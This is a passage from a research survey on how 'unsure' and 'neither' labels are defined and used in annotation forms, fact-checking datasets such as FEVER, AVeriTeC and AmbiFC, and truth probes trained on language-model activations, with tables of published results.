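| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% | 79.2% | 70.4% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive first | 58.5% | 28.2% | 80.2% | 68.1% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all for offensive | 54.4% | 33.5% | 79.7% | 70.1% |
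| All tweets for offensive, then all for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% | 79.4% | 69.6% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of a model's accuracy on tweets that have the label and its accuracy on tweets that don't, so guessing scores 50%. Changing the layout shifted the share of labels by about 7 percentage points and balanced accuracy by 2 or 3. People can reasonably disagree about what is offensive, so the pooled labels aren't the truth, and these scores don't show which layout produced the best labels. Kern and colleagues don't recommend a particular layout.

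The experiment varied the layout, but none of the five layouts let annotators answer "I can't tell." On the single screen, "neither" was a substantive answer, meaning that a tweet was neither hateful nor offensive. A similar experiment comparing forms with and without an "unsure" option would fill a gap, because Shah and Zhou measured labels but trained no models on them, and the digit study had no comparison form.

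Still, the results suggest that an "unsure" button that finishes a claim in one click might attract extra use, especially late in a session. Annotators applied both labels least often on the single screen, where one click on "neither" or on a single label was enough to move on. They may have been saving effort, although Kern and colleagues point out that seeing the two categories together could also have made people draw sharper distinctions. In the layouts where annotators went through all the tweets twice, they used each label less when it came second. This would fit fatigue, but the researchers hadn't tested for it.

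### Mistakes and disagreements that annotators stand by

Annotators may disagree because some made mistakes or because they read the item differently. In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) separate these causes using a dataset in which four annotators read 500 pairs of sentences, decided whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither, and explained each choice. Two months later, the same annotators reviewed everyone's labels and explanations, including their own, without knowing who had written them.

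This gives two definitions of an error. A label can differ from the consensus, or the annotator can reject it herself on review. Chew and colleagues found that ambiguity had opposite effects on the two:

| | Odds ratio for ambiguous items | Estimated error rate, other items | Estimated error rate, ambiguous items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differs from the consensus | 9.05 | 6% | 35% |
| Annotator later rejects her own label | 0.68 | 8% | 6% |

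(The error rates follow from the odds in their statistical models and describe a typical annotator.)

The first odds ratio is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers used the annotations themselves to decide which items were ambiguous, and items on which people disagree will naturally contain more departures from the consensus. The second result is harder to explain that way. People who had labelled ambiguous items were, if anything, less likely to change their minds, but the study had only four annotators, so the finding may not hold for others.

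If it does hold, an "unsure" button would miss many ambiguous claims. Two annotators can read "Cleopatra was Egyptian" differently and give it opposite labels without either feeling unsure. To find such claims, developers would have to collect several labels per claim and ask for reasons. Harvey and colleagues list retraining, feedback and removing annotators as remedies for error, but none of these would help when an annotator has good reason to defend the label.

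An "unsure"-type answer can be a mistake. In an invented example from Chew and colleagues, an annotator labels the claim "A recent study proves that coffee cures depression" as "unverifiable". They count this as an error because the claim is false. If most annotators made the same error, a dataset that records only agreement between them wouldn't reveal it.

### What papers report about their forms

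Anyone who trains a model on an existing dataset needs to know which answers its annotators could give. In *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) used a language model to extract details of how 1,603 natural language processing papers, published between 2018 and 2025, described 2,667 annotation tasks. The model's answers agreed with a set of checked answers about as well as human readers agreed with each other. The papers often stated how researchers recruited annotators and how much data was labelled, but often left out annotators' training and pay, how disagreements were settled, and how closely annotators agreed.

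The audit scores each task by the share of relevant details that the paper reports. Ten details apply to every task, including pay, the number of annotators and whether the guidelines are available, but the list of answer options isn't one of them. A paper could report all ten without mentioning whether annotators could choose "unsure", so the audit doesn't measure how often papers document that option. Published guidelines may show whether that option existed, if they reproduce the form. Without them, a developer who finds only "true" and "false" in a dataset can't tell whether annotators were able to judge every claim, had no way to abstain, or did abstain and had those answers deleted before publication.

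## Fact-checking datasets and the claims they cannot settle

Fact-checking datasets make this easier to check, because their builders publish the list of labels and usually include one for claims that the evidence doesn't settle. But these labels describe the evidence, so annotators decide whether a text supports a claim, refutes it or does neither, and are supposed to ignore what they already know. Builders define "neither" differently, so the same claim can get different labels in different datasets.

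### "Not enough info" in FEVER

Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018) set the pattern with *FEVER*, a collection of 185,445 claims. Annotators wrote claims from Wikipedia sentences and altered many of them, for example by negating a claim or swapping one person for another. Annotators who had not seen the original sentence then labelled each claim "supported", "refuted" or "not enough info". The researchers advised them to spend no more than two or three minutes on each.

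Annotators were supposed to choose "not enough info" when nothing in Wikipedia could settle the claim. They couldn't check all of Wikipedia in three minutes, so in practice the label meant that the annotator had not found enough evidence. When experts with no time limit searched for every relevant sentence, they found that the ordinary annotators had recorded 72% of them. Much of the missed evidence was redundant, so the labels are better than that figure suggests. For "Akshay Kumar is an actor", an expert added 34 sentences, mostly from lists of his films. When the researchers checked 227 examples, only four had the wrong label.

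Thorne and colleagues asked annotators to be cautious. A sentence that calls Shakira a Colombian singer does not refute "Shakira is Canadian", because people can hold two nationalities. The claim therefore gets "not enough info", though most people would call it false. Thorne and colleagues also avoided the words "true" and "false" in their labels because Wikipedia is only one source. A developer who treats "not enough info" as "nobody knows" would teach a model to withhold many answers it could give.

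About 26% of the claims have this label. It mostly doesn't cover ambiguous claims, because the researchers removed the 6.6% of claims that annotators flagged as too vague or ambiguous, such as "Sons of Anarchy premiered".

Five people labelled each of 7,506 claims, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.684. Kappa measures how far agreement exceeds chance:

κ = (P − E) / (1 − E),

where P is the share of pairs of annotators who agree and E is the share expected if they picked labels at random with the same overall frequencies. The frequencies in FEVER put E at about 0.38, so two annotators agreed on roughly 80% of claims.

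### The missing-evidence shortcut

Every supported or refuted claim in FEVER comes with the sentences that settle it, but a "not enough info" claim comes with none. A classifier that reads a claim and a passage together needs a passage for every training example, so its builders have to supply one for these claims. Thorne and colleagues tried picking a random sentence from Wikipedia and, separately, picking a sentence from the page their search system ranked closest to the claim. For "Shakira is Canadian", the first method might pick a sentence about a railway station, and the second a sentence about Shakira's albums.

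They trained a model on each kind of passage. The results below are for the more accurate of their two model designs:

| Passage supplied for "not enough info" | Accuracy, annotators' evidence | Accuracy, retrieved evidence | Accuracy, retrieved evidence must also be correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sentence | 88.0% | 50.4% | 23.5% |
| Sentence from the nearest page | 80.8% | 52.1% | 32.6% |

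Random sentences look better in the first column because the model can spot them by topic alone. When the claim is about a singer and the passage is about a railway station, the model doesn't have to judge whether a relevant passage settles the claim. In the other columns, a search system finds the passages, and they are usually on the right subject. There, the model trained on random sentences tended to label related but uninformative passages as support or refutation. It had learned to abstain only when the passage was off topic, although it should abstain whenever the passage doesn't settle the claim.

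Under the scoring rule in the last column, a verdict of "supported" or "refuted" counts only if the system also finds the right evidence, but "not enough info" needs no evidence. A third of the test claims have that label, so a program that always answered "not enough info" would score 33.3%, higher than the 31.9% scored by the best system in the paper.

### Disputed claims in Climate-FEVER

FEVER has no label for claims with evidence on both sides. Diggelmann, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2020), in *CLIMATE-FEVER*, added one for 1,535 real claims about climate change that they had collected from the web. A program retrieved five Wikipedia sentences for each claim, and annotators marked each sentence as supporting the claim, refuting it or not giving enough information. They never chose "disputed" themselves. The researchers worked it out afterwards:

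| Verdicts on the five sentences | Label for the claim | Claims |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supports, none refutes | Supported | 655 (43%) |
| At least one refutes, none supports | Refuted | 253 (16%) |
| At least one of each | Disputed | 153 (10%) |
| None supports or refutes | Not enough info | 474 (31%) |

A claim can therefore count as disputed even if scientists don't dispute it. One example is "Droughts and floods have not changed since we've been using fossil fuels". A single sentence supported it by reporting research that found little change in drought over 60 years. Annotators counted three sentences against it, although one of them said only that changes in floods and droughts were hard to identify.

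The rule for ties matters even more. Each sentence took its majority label, or "not enough info" if the vote was tied. In six of the ten batches, exactly two people judged each sentence, so every disagreement was a tie. Those pairs disagreed on 25% to 60% of the sentences, depending on the batch, and all of those sentences became "not enough info", even where one annotator saw clear support and the other clear refutation. The label therefore covers both missing evidence and disagreement about evidence that was present.

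Diggelmann and colleagues then tested a model trained on FEVER on the climate claims, leaving out the disputed ones because the model had no label for them. Its accuracy was 78% on FEVER and 39% on the climate claims, less than the 47% it would have scored by answering "supported" every time. It abstained far too often, answering "not enough info" to 80% of the supported claims. The random-sentence shortcut can't explain this, because the researchers had used retrieved sentences for all three classes in training. They attribute it to the difference between real claims and FEVER's short, artificial ones.

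Later users of the dataset also dropped the new label, so it could not affect any model trained on their versions. *The Choice of Knowledge Base in Automated Claim Checking* (2021) excludes the disputed claims, and *Automatic Claim Review for Climate Science via Explanation Generation* (2021) keeps only claims with a majority label of "supports" or "refutes".

### Missing and conflicting evidence in AVeriTeC

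In *AVeriTeC* (2023), Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos had annotators distinguish missing evidence from conflicting evidence. The dataset contains 4,568 claims that journalists at 50 fact-checking organisations had examined. Besides "supported" and "refuted", annotators could choose "not enough evidence", for claims on which they found too little, or "conflicting evidence/cherrypicking". The last label covers both claims on which sources legitimately disagree and claims that are technically true but mislead by leaving out context. Combining them complicates training, because a model that treats the whole class as unsettled would learn to withhold judgment on some true claims.

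One annotator wrote questions about each claim, answered them from the web and gave a verdict. Another saw only the questions and answers and gave a separate verdict. If the verdicts differed, new annotators repeated both steps. If they still differed, the researchers discarded the claim. About 27% of the claims in the finished dataset needed a second round. This makes the remaining labels more reliable but removes claims whose evidence people kept reading differently.

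In the training data, 9.2% of claims have the label for missing evidence and 6.4% the label for conflict. Models did badly on both. The scores below are F1, which combines the share of a model's verdicts in a class that are right with the share of that class it finds (1 is perfect):

| System | Supported | Refuted | Conflicting | Not enough evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, annotators' evidence | 0.48 | 0.74 | 0.15 | 0.59 |
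| Baseline, retrieved evidence | 0.41 | 0.69 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| GPT-3.5, writing its own evidence | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.02 | 0.20 |

The baseline judged each answer separately and labeled a claim conflicted if at least one answer supported it and at least one refuted it. Under this rule, a single misclassified answer can create a false conflict. Suppose each of 1,000 claims has three answers, and the model classifies 10% of answers as pointing the opposite way. It will then flag a claim whose answers all agree as conflicted 27% of the time (1 − 0.9³ − 0.1³). If 63 claims are really conflicted and the model flags them all, it will also flag about 250 of the other 937, so only one flag in five will be right. The real baseline did worse, with only one in ten of its flags right even when it had the annotators' evidence.

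The fall from 0.59 to 0.16 on missing evidence may involve a shortcut like FEVER's. When annotators couldn't answer a question, they recorded "No answer could be found", and a model can match that phrase almost directly to the correct label. A search engine nearly always returns something, so a model relying on search results would rarely see that cue.

More recent results don't show whether this has improved. *ClaimCheck* (2025) compares systems on AVeriTeC's development claims but gives no scores by class. The best system labeled 75.2% of the claims correctly, and GPT-4o without any evidence labeled 53.2% correctly. Answering "refuted" every time would score 61%. The two unsettled classes make up only 14.6% of the claims, so a system could score 85% without ever using either label. The systems compared use models from 2024 and 2025, and newer models now outperform them.

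### Disagreement in AmbiFC

The claims in AmbiFC began as yes-or-no questions that people had typed into a search engine. For the first version, described in *Evidence-based Verification for Real World Information Needs* (Thorne, Glockner and colleagues, 2021), annotators reworded the questions as 10,987 claims, such as "Sweet Italian sausage is the same as mild". Other annotators read sections of a Wikipedia page and marked each section as supporting the claim, refuting it or neutral. Two people read every section, and three more read it if either of them had found evidence.

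Each verdict applies to a claim paired with one section, so a claim can have several verdicts. In 15% of cases, one section supported the claim and another refuted it, usually because the answer depended on place or time. For example, "The legal drinking age is 18" is true in Britain but false in the United States. Naming a country in the claim would settle it, while more evidence would only add to the conflict.

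Annotators also disagreed about single sections, with a kappa of 0.361. They split between "supports" and "refutes" in 6,248 cases, and between one of those labels and "neutral" in 31,144, about five times as many. Most of these disagreements were therefore about whether the evidence was sufficient, rather than whether it supported or refuted the claim.

The 2021 version of the dataset left out most of the disagreement among annotators. The researchers used a program called MACE to infer a single label from the votes, and dropped the 5% of annotations with the least certain labels. The later version, renamed AmbiFC, keeps the disagreement so that developers can train models on it.

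### One claim under four sets of rules

"Cleopatra was Egyptian" shows how much the rules matter. Suppose annotators have two sentences: "Cleopatra was born in Egypt and ruled it" and "Her family was descended from a Macedonian Greek general". If the claim gets past any filter for ambiguous wording, the likely results are:

| Dataset | Likely label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| FEVER | Not enough info | As with Shakira, neither sentence rules out the other reading |
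| Climate-FEVER | Disputed | One sentence supports the claim and the other counts against it |
| AVeriTeC | Conflicting evidence/cherrypicking | The claim is true in one sense but omits her descent |
| AmbiFC | Perhaps two votes for "supports", one for "neutral", two for "refutes" | Annotators read "Egyptian" differently |

Small changes in procedure would alter these labels again. If Climate-FEVER's two annotators disagreed about the first sentence, the tie would change that sentence's label to "not enough info", and the claim would be labeled "refuted" based on the second sentence. AVeriTeC's annotators add missing context before they look for evidence. If the original article was about ancestry, they might rewrite the claim as "Cleopatra was of Egyptian descent" and label it "refuted".

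If a developer pools these datasets and merges every unsettled label into one "neither" class, that class will combine several reasons for abstaining. Because climate claims and search queries look different, the model might learn to recognize which dataset a claim came from and apply that dataset's rules.

### Whether finer labels lower agreement

Dataset builders have a practical reason to prefer fewer labels, since annotators agree less when they have more to choose from. This is partly arithmetic, because two annotators who agree on a narrow label also agree on the broader one that contains it. Splitting a label can therefore never raise the share of claims on which they agree.

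Kappa may fall only slightly, though, because chance agreement falls too. Suppose two annotators each label 40% of claims supported, 40% refuted and 20% unsettled, and agree on 80% of claims. Chance agreement is 36%, so kappa is 0.69. If "unsettled" is then split into two equally common classes, and the annotators disagree about which one applies to 4% of all claims, agreement falls to 76%, chance agreement to 34% and kappa to 0.64.

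The published figures don't suggest that the number of labels is the main problem:

| Dataset | Labels offered to annotators | What annotators judged | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 3 | A claim, after finding evidence | 0.68 |
| AVeriTeC | 4 | A claim, after finding evidence | 0.50 |
| AmbiFC, first version | 3 | A claim and a section | 0.36 |
| Climate-FEVER | 3 | A claim and a sentence | 0.33 |

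(The figure for Climate-FEVER is Krippendorff's alpha, a similar measure. The others are Fleiss' kappa.)

AVeriTeC offered the most labels and had the second-highest agreement. Schlichtkrull and colleagues prefer a different kappa, which sets chance agreement at one in four because there are four labels, and gives 0.619. That score implies that annotators agreed on about 71% of the 100 claims they labelled twice. The lowest scores come from real claims with three labels. In AmbiFC, agreement was much higher on the introductions of Wikipedia pages (0.52) than on later sections, although the labels were the same. The text being labelled seems to affect agreement more than the set of labels does, but none of these projects tested this properly by giving the same claims to one group with three labels and another with four.

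Defenders of finer labels reply that low agreement can be informative, but this holds only if the disagreement comes from the claim. The votes on "Cleopatra was Egyptian", for example, show that the claim has two readings, which unanimous "not enough info" labels would hide. Some of the disagreement in Climate-FEVER probably came from inexperience, because two people doing the task for a second time reached agreement of 0.43, well above the average. Diggelmann and colleagues add that experts on the topic agreed more, but one of the two batches they cite scored 0.11, among the lowest. Developers can separate the causes by asking annotators to review their labels later, as Chew and colleagues did, because disagreement that remains after the review is more likely to reflect the claim.

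### Whether annotators' politics change their labels

Political evidence could be a special case, because annotators might interpret it in favour of their own side. In *Whose truth is it anyway?*, van der Velden, Loecherbach and colleagues (2025) tested a related task on 2,000 people in the Netherlands and 2,000 in the United States. Participants read a sentence about a party's view and said whether the party supported a policy, opposed it or had taken no stance, or they answered "don't know". They judged what the sentence meant, not whether it was true, so the experiment is better evidence of how people read evidence than of how they judge disputed facts.

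Some sentences were clear, such as one in which Democrats called for a tax on carbon emissions. Others did not make the direction clear, such as one in which Democrats wanted a different tax system. In half the cases the researchers replaced the party's name with "X".

People's political distance from a party had no overall effect on whether they labelled its position correctly. For vague sentences, the effects were small, and their direction varied with the country and the definition of a correct answer. Vagueness mattered far more. In an exploratory analysis, 85% of people read a stance into vague sentences when they saw the party's name, and 80% did so when they didn't. The strictly correct answer was "no stance", which was one of the options. The question may have discouraged that answer by asking for the party's position, which implies that there is one. Inferring a stance can also be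 reasonable, since someone who wants a different tax system can be described as against the present one.

Shen and colleagues, by contrast, found a large partisan gap when people answered factual questions, possibly because their participants had to supply the facts themselves, while van der Velden and colleagues gave people a text to read. If so, fact-checking forms that show annotators the evidence may reduce partisan guessing, but annotators will still infer verdicts from passages that only hint at them. A "not enough info" label doesn't prevent that unless the instructions explain how explicit the evidence must be, as FEVER's did with an example about Shakira.

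### Training on the votes or on the majority

Developers who keep the votes can use them as soft labels, much as the digit study did with "unsure" answers. Suppose five annotators judge a claim against a passage, and three choose "supported" and two "not enough info". A model trained on the majority label learns to give "supported" a probability near 1, while one trained on the votes learns to give it 0.6.

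Both models give "supported" the highest probability, so accuracy doesn't distinguish them. But a chatbot that asserts a claim only when its probability is above 0.8 would assert this one after training on the majority label and withhold it after training on the votes.

*Learning from Disagreement* (Uma, Fornaciari and colleagues, 2021) compared the two approaches on six datasets, from part-of-speech tagging to image recognition. Soft labels beat majority labels, and even experts' labels, on large datasets with many judgments per item from good annotators, both on accuracy and on measures that compare a model's probabilities with the votes. Where those conditions didn't hold, models that learned from both the experts' labels and the votes were generally the most accurate. The ranking of methods depended heavily on the measure, which may help explain why Jamison and Gurevych (2015), using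 only measures like accuracy, found no advantage for soft labels.

None of the six is a fact-checking dataset. The closest has only 800 items and tests whether one text follows from another. The requirement for many judgments also rules out much of Climate-FEVER, where most sentences have two votes. A soft label made from two votes can only be 0, 0.5 or 1, so one careless annotator can change it by 0.5. AmbiFC has five votes on sections with evidence, which gives finer probabilities, but one careless vote can still change them by 0.2.

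## Truth probes trained with a "neither" class

The fact-checking datasets teach models to produce verdicts. Researchers also use true/false labels to test whether a language model already separates true statements from false ones internally. They leave the model unchanged and train a classifier called a truth probe on its activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. Many probes have learned only from true and false statements. Adding a "neither" class lets a probe set aside statements that the model can't judge, but the "neither" label must then describe what the model knows, which human labels don't record.

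### How a two-way probe works

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a series of layers. Each layer produces thousands of numbers, called activations, for every token. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, took the activations from the punctuation mark at the end of each statement. They chose that position after swapping activations between two prompts, one stating that Toronto is in Canada and the other that Chicago is. Swaps at the end of the statement strongly affected whether the model answered "TRUE" or "FALSE".

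Their mean-difference probe averages the activations of the true statements (μ₊) and of the false ones (μ₋), and subtracts one from the other:

θ = μ₊ − μ₋.

A new statement with activations x then has a probability of being true of

p(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ·x)),

where θ·x multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products.

Suppose each activation had only two numbers, and the averages were (1, 0) for true statements and (−1, 0) for false ones, so θ is (2, 0). An ordinary true statement at (1.5, 0) gets a probability of 0.95. A statement about a place that doesn't exist might be at (1.2, 6), unlike anything in the training data. It still gets 0.92, because θ gives the second number no weight, since its average is the same for true and false statements.

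There is fairly good evidence that, for ordinary statements, such probes find something related to truth. Marks and Tegmark trained probes on comparisons such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four". On the two larger models they studied, with 13 and 70 billion parameters, these probes sorted Spanish–English translations with over 95% accuracy. The probes were not simply detecting likely text, which can be false. For example, the 70-billion-parameter model ranks France as the most likely country to follow "The city of Paris is not in". Probes trained to tell likely text from unlikely text did worse than chance on some datasets where likelihood and truth conflict. Adding θ to a false statement's activations also changed the model's answers. In one test on the 13-billion-parameter model, it moved them 85% of the way to the answers for true statements.

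*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) offers one explanation of why a model would develop such a direction. In the training data, true statements tended to appear with other true statements, and false ones with other false ones. A very small model first memorised individual facts and later learned to separate true from false, which helped it predict the text that followed. This explanation depends on facts the model has stored, so it's not clear what it implies for names absent from the training data.

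Marks and Tegmark deliberately used only simple, uncontroversial statements, so they acknowledge that their probes can't distinguish "true" from "commonly believed" or "verifiable". Their training data also contained no claims whose truth can't be determined, as if developers had removed every claim labeled "neither".

### A definition based on what the model knows

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, define three classes by how strongly a model's stored knowledge supports a claim. They set a threshold t, which is above 0.5 and at most 1:

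- The claim is true for the model if P(claim) ≥ t.
- It is false for the model if P(not claim) ≥ t.
- It is neither if both probabilities are below t.

A model whose only relevant information is how common left-handedness is would give "Cleopatra was left-handed" a probability of about 0.1 and its negation 0.9. If t is 0.8, the claim counts as false, but if t is 0.95, it counts as neither. The definition therefore allows for "I can't tell", unlike Friedl and colleagues' definition of honesty.

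The "neither" class also combines two reasons for abstaining, that the model lacks the relevant knowledge and that the statement has no truth value. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad write that a probe should distinguish these cases, but their probe has a single "neither" output for both.

### Statements about places that don't exist

The experiments don't fix t or measure these probabilities directly. Researchers rarely know everything a model read in training, so they can't easily find real facts it has never met. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad instead made up names and wrote statements about them:

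| Dataset | True | False | Neither | Example of a "neither" statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City Locations | 2,768 | 2,732 | 1,752 | The city of Staakess is located in Marbate |
| Medical Indications | 2,961 | 2,942 | 1,000 | Alostat is indicated for the treatment of candigemia |
| Word Definitions | 2,469 | 2,531 | 3,500 | Kharter is not a synonym of a greging |

(The medical counts come from Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Representational and Behavioral Stability of Truth in Large Language Models*, who reused the data. The original breakdown adds up to 380 fewer statements than the original total.)

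The real names came from a geographical database, a drug database and a dictionary. To make up names, a program counted how often each group of three letters followed another in real names and chose letters with the same frequencies. If "ber" led to "erg" in 30 of its 40 occurrences, the program added "g" after "ber" 75% of the time. It used groups of two letters for country names. About half the statements in each class contain "not".

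The researchers then removed names that turned out to exist. Of 500 invented cities, 310 were absent from the geographical database. They searched the web for those 310 and dropped any that differed from a real city by only a letter or two, which left 219. A program built every "neither" statement from two invented names, which determined its label without an annotator's judgment.

### Three probes and a rule for abstaining

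The method, called sAwMIL, trains three probes. One separates true statements from all others, another does the same for false statements, and the third for "neither" statements. Each probe reads every token in a statement instead of only the last, because the researchers didn't want to assume where the useful signal would be.

Training the first probe starts with a rough classifier that scores every token. A token from a true statement becomes a positive example only if it scores highly and belongs to the part that completes the claim, such as "Latvia" in "The city of Riga is in Latvia". The other tokens become negative examples. A second classifier then learns a flat boundary between the two groups. The other two probes are trained the same way for their own classes.

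A further step turns the three scores into probabilities. If z₁, z₂ and z₃ are the scores after rescaling, the probability of class k is

pₖ = e^(zₖ) / (e^(z₁) + e^(z₂) + e^(z₃)).

The probe can also abstain, using a technique called conformal prediction. For each possible label, it calculates how badly the label fits:

s = (1 − (p − p′)) / 2,

where p is the probability of that label and p′ is the highest probability among the other two. The researchers calculate s for the correct labels of statements they had set aside, and choose a cut-off that 90% of those values fall below. The probe gives a verdict only if exactly one label is below the cut-off. With an invented cut-off of 0.30, it works like this:

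| Probability of true / false / neither | Misfit of true / false / neither | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 / 0.10 / 0.20 | 0.25 / 0.80 / 0.75 | True |
| 0.05 / 0.05 / 0.90 | 0.93 / 0.93 / 0.08 | Neither |
| 0.45 / 0.15 / 0.40 | 0.48 / 0.65 / 0.53 | Probe abstains |

The second and third rows show the difference between "neither" and abstaining. The probe answers "neither" when a statement resembles the ones about invented names, and abstains when it can't tell which of the three classes the statement belongs to. An annotation form would need separate buttons for "neither" and "I can't choose a label" to record this difference.

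Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad describe a verdict as having a 90% chance of being correct. The usual, weaker guarantee is that the correct label will be below the cut-off for about 90% of new statements, provided that they come from the same source as the ones set aside. That guarantee doesn't cover claims about Cleopatra's left hand, because they come from a different source.

### Results across 16 models

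Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad tested the probe on 16 open models from 2024, with 3 to 15 billion parameters. Some were base models, trained only to continue text, and others were chat versions, trained further to follow instructions. The results may not carry over to the much larger models now in use.

The researchers compared the three-way probe with three alternatives. They extended the mean-difference probe with conformal intervals, and counted a statement as "neither" if its score was unusual for both true and false statements. They also trained a simpler three-way probe on the last token only, and they asked the models directly. The table gives the median of the published scores for the 16 models, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance:

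| Method | Cities | Medicines | Words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model | 0.56 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| Two-way probe with conformal intervals | 0.63 | 0.43 | 0.34 |
| Three-way probe, trained on the last token | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.74 |
| Three-way probe, trained on all tokens | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.86 |

(For every method except the two-way probe, which always gives a verdict, the score is multiplied by the share of statements that received one.)

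The full three-way probe abstained on about 11% of statements about cities, 17% of those about medicines and 5% of those about words. It scored 0.88 on cities, and fell short of a perfect score mostly because it abstained, since nearly all the verdicts it gave were correct.

The probes differed most on "neither" statements. On word definitions with the chat version of Qwen-2.5-14B, the two-way probe identified only 7% of these statements, while the three-way probe identified almost all. The two-way probe did somewhat better on other models, such as the base version of Gemma-7B, where it identified 28%.

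This comparison favours the three-way probe because it trained on hundreds of invented-name statements and the two-way probe trained on none. It shows that a probe can learn to recognise such statements when they have their own label, but can't be relied on to separate them from true and false statements otherwise. The gap between the two three-way probes suggests that a good part of the improvement comes from reading every token.

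The two-way probe's mistakes support the warning about dropping "neither" labels from training. It classified 65% of the statements about invented cities as true on the base version of Llama-3-8B, but 71% as false on the base version of Llama-3.2-3B. The training data didn't determine how to classify these statements, so the results depended on the model.

### What the models answered when asked

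The researchers also gave each model a statement and a numbered list of answers, which included "neither". The three models below, all chat versions, erred in very different ways:

| Model and dataset | Answers to true statements | Answers to false statements | Answers to "neither" statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-14B, words | 55% true, 32% false, 13% neither | 6% true, 89% false, 6% neither | 1% true, 37% false, 62% neither |
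| Llama-3.1-8B, words | 54% true, 46% false | 21% true, 79% false | 6% true, 94% false |
| Mistral-7B, medicines | 47% true, 4% false, 49% neither | 7% true, 9% false, 85% neither | 3% true, 97% neither |

(Some rows don't add up to 100% because of rounding.)

Mistral did very well at identifying "neither" statements, but it also labeled most false statements and half the true ones "neither". Measuring only how many undeterminable claims a model identifies would miss this over-abstention.

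Llama-3.1-8B almost never used "neither" on word definitions. Half the invented-word statements contain "not", and even if all the model's "true" answers fell on those negated statements, it still called about 88% of them false. So it called most statements like "Kharter is a synonym of a greging" false, and most of their negations too. Whether that is inconsistent depends on how one treats sentences about things that don't exist, and philosophers disagree about this. Bertrand Russell thought "The present King of France is bald" is false, and he allowed a reading on which "The present King of France is not bald" is also false. P. F. Strawson argued that such sentences are neither true nor false. The dataset's labels match Strawson's view, though Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad can also defend them by pointing out that the model has no knowledge of a kharter.

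Small changes to the instructions, such as replacing "correct" with "true" or reordering the answers, sometimes changed a model's score considerably. Each percentage therefore describes a model with a particular prompt. A fixed preference for one answer, like the lean towards "no" that Braun found, may explain some of the scores.

### Counting invented names as true

Dies and colleagues, two of whom wrote the earlier paper, asked how much the treatment of "neither" statements affects how a probe classifies true ones. They used the same 16 models and three subjects, and added statements from well-known fiction, such as "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean". Like the statements with invented names, these refer to things that don't exist, but many of those things had probably appeared in the models' training data.

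The researchers first trained a version of sAwMIL to separate true statements from everything else. This puts "neither" and "false" statements in one class, which is defensible because the class is labelled "not true" rather than "false". They then moved one group of statements into the "true" class, retrained the probe and tested it on the same true statements. A retraction is a true statement that the first probe accepted and the retrained one rejected.

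| Group counted as true | Retractions, cities | Retractions, medicines | Retractions, words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented names | 2.1% | 4.5% | 32.7% |
| Familiar fiction | 0.4% | 0.6% | 4.1% |
| Random noise | 1.8% | 0.9% | 2.6% |

These are percentages of all the true test statements, added up over the 16 models. The loss on word definitions is 32.7% of all true statements, but 47% of those the first probe had accepted.

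The last row is a control in which the researchers replaced real activations with random numbers that had similar averages and spread. On cities, relabelling noise disrupted the probe almost as much as relabelling invented names, so that result is weak evidence that the statements' meaning mattered. On medicines, and especially on words, relabelling invented names was far more disruptive than relabelling noise.

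Dies and colleagues conclude that unfamiliar content makes a model's judgments of truth less stable. Group size could explain part of the result. The word dataset has 3,500 invented-name statements and 2,469 true ones, so after relabelling, 59% of the "true" class consisted of invented names. If tokens from the invented-name statements had most of the high scores in the first stage of training, tokens from real true statements would have become negative examples, and the retrained probe would reject more of the real true statements. Group size can't easily explain the result on medicines, where relabelling 1,000 invented-name statements caused 4.5% retractions and relabelling 804 fictional ones caused only 0.6%.

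The choice of probe matters even more. When the researchers repeated the test with a mean-difference probe, the order reversed. Relabelling fiction now caused losses of 23.8% on cities, 46.7% on medicines and 16.8% on words, while relabelling invented names caused losses of at most 3% on each. They attribute this to a weakness of the mean-difference probe, not to the models.

The distances between activations can explain both results. In most of the models, activations for fictional statements were far from those for true and false ones, while activations for invented names were close to them. A distant group shifts an average a lot, so moving fiction into the "true" class greatly changes the mean-difference probe. The sAwMIL boundary depends mainly on the points nearest to it, so invented names affect it more. The retraction rates therefore depend on both the probe and the model, and don't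 show on their own that the model's beliefs are unstable.

The researchers also tested the models without a probe. They put 100 statements from one group into the prompt, then asked whether a real statement was true, false or neither. They counted a retraction whenever a model accepted a true statement on its own but no longer accepted it with the 100 statements in the prompt.

| Statements added to the prompt | Retractions, cities | Retractions, medicines | Retractions, words |
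|---|---|---|---|
| Invented names | 36.3% | 27.1% | 21.4% |
| Familiar fiction | 26.1% | 24.6% | 18.4% |

Invented names again did more damage, but the difference was only about 3 points except on cities. The models had initially accepted just 40 to 61% of the true statements. Invented names made them stop accepting 59% of those statements on cities, 66% on medicines and 53% on words.

This test had no equivalent of the noise control. A hundred ordinary true statements, or a few pages of unrelated text, might also have led these small models to change many answers. The retractions include changes from "true" to either "neither" or "false", so they don't show whether the models came to reject the true statements or only became more cautious. The experiment still suggests that the text around a claim in a prompt can matter as much as whether the form offers "neither".

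### Unfamiliar names or missing truth value

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad conclude that models carry a third signal for statements that are neither true nor false. But every "neither" statement in their datasets contains names that the model has never met, so a probe could get nearly all of them right by detecting unfamiliar names. Other kinds of statement would separate the possible explanations:

| Statement | "Neither" if the probe detects missing truth value? | "Neither" if it detects lack of support in the model? | "Neither" if it detects unfamiliar names? |
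|---|---|---|---|
| Staakess is in Marbate | Yes, on Strawson's view | Yes | Yes |
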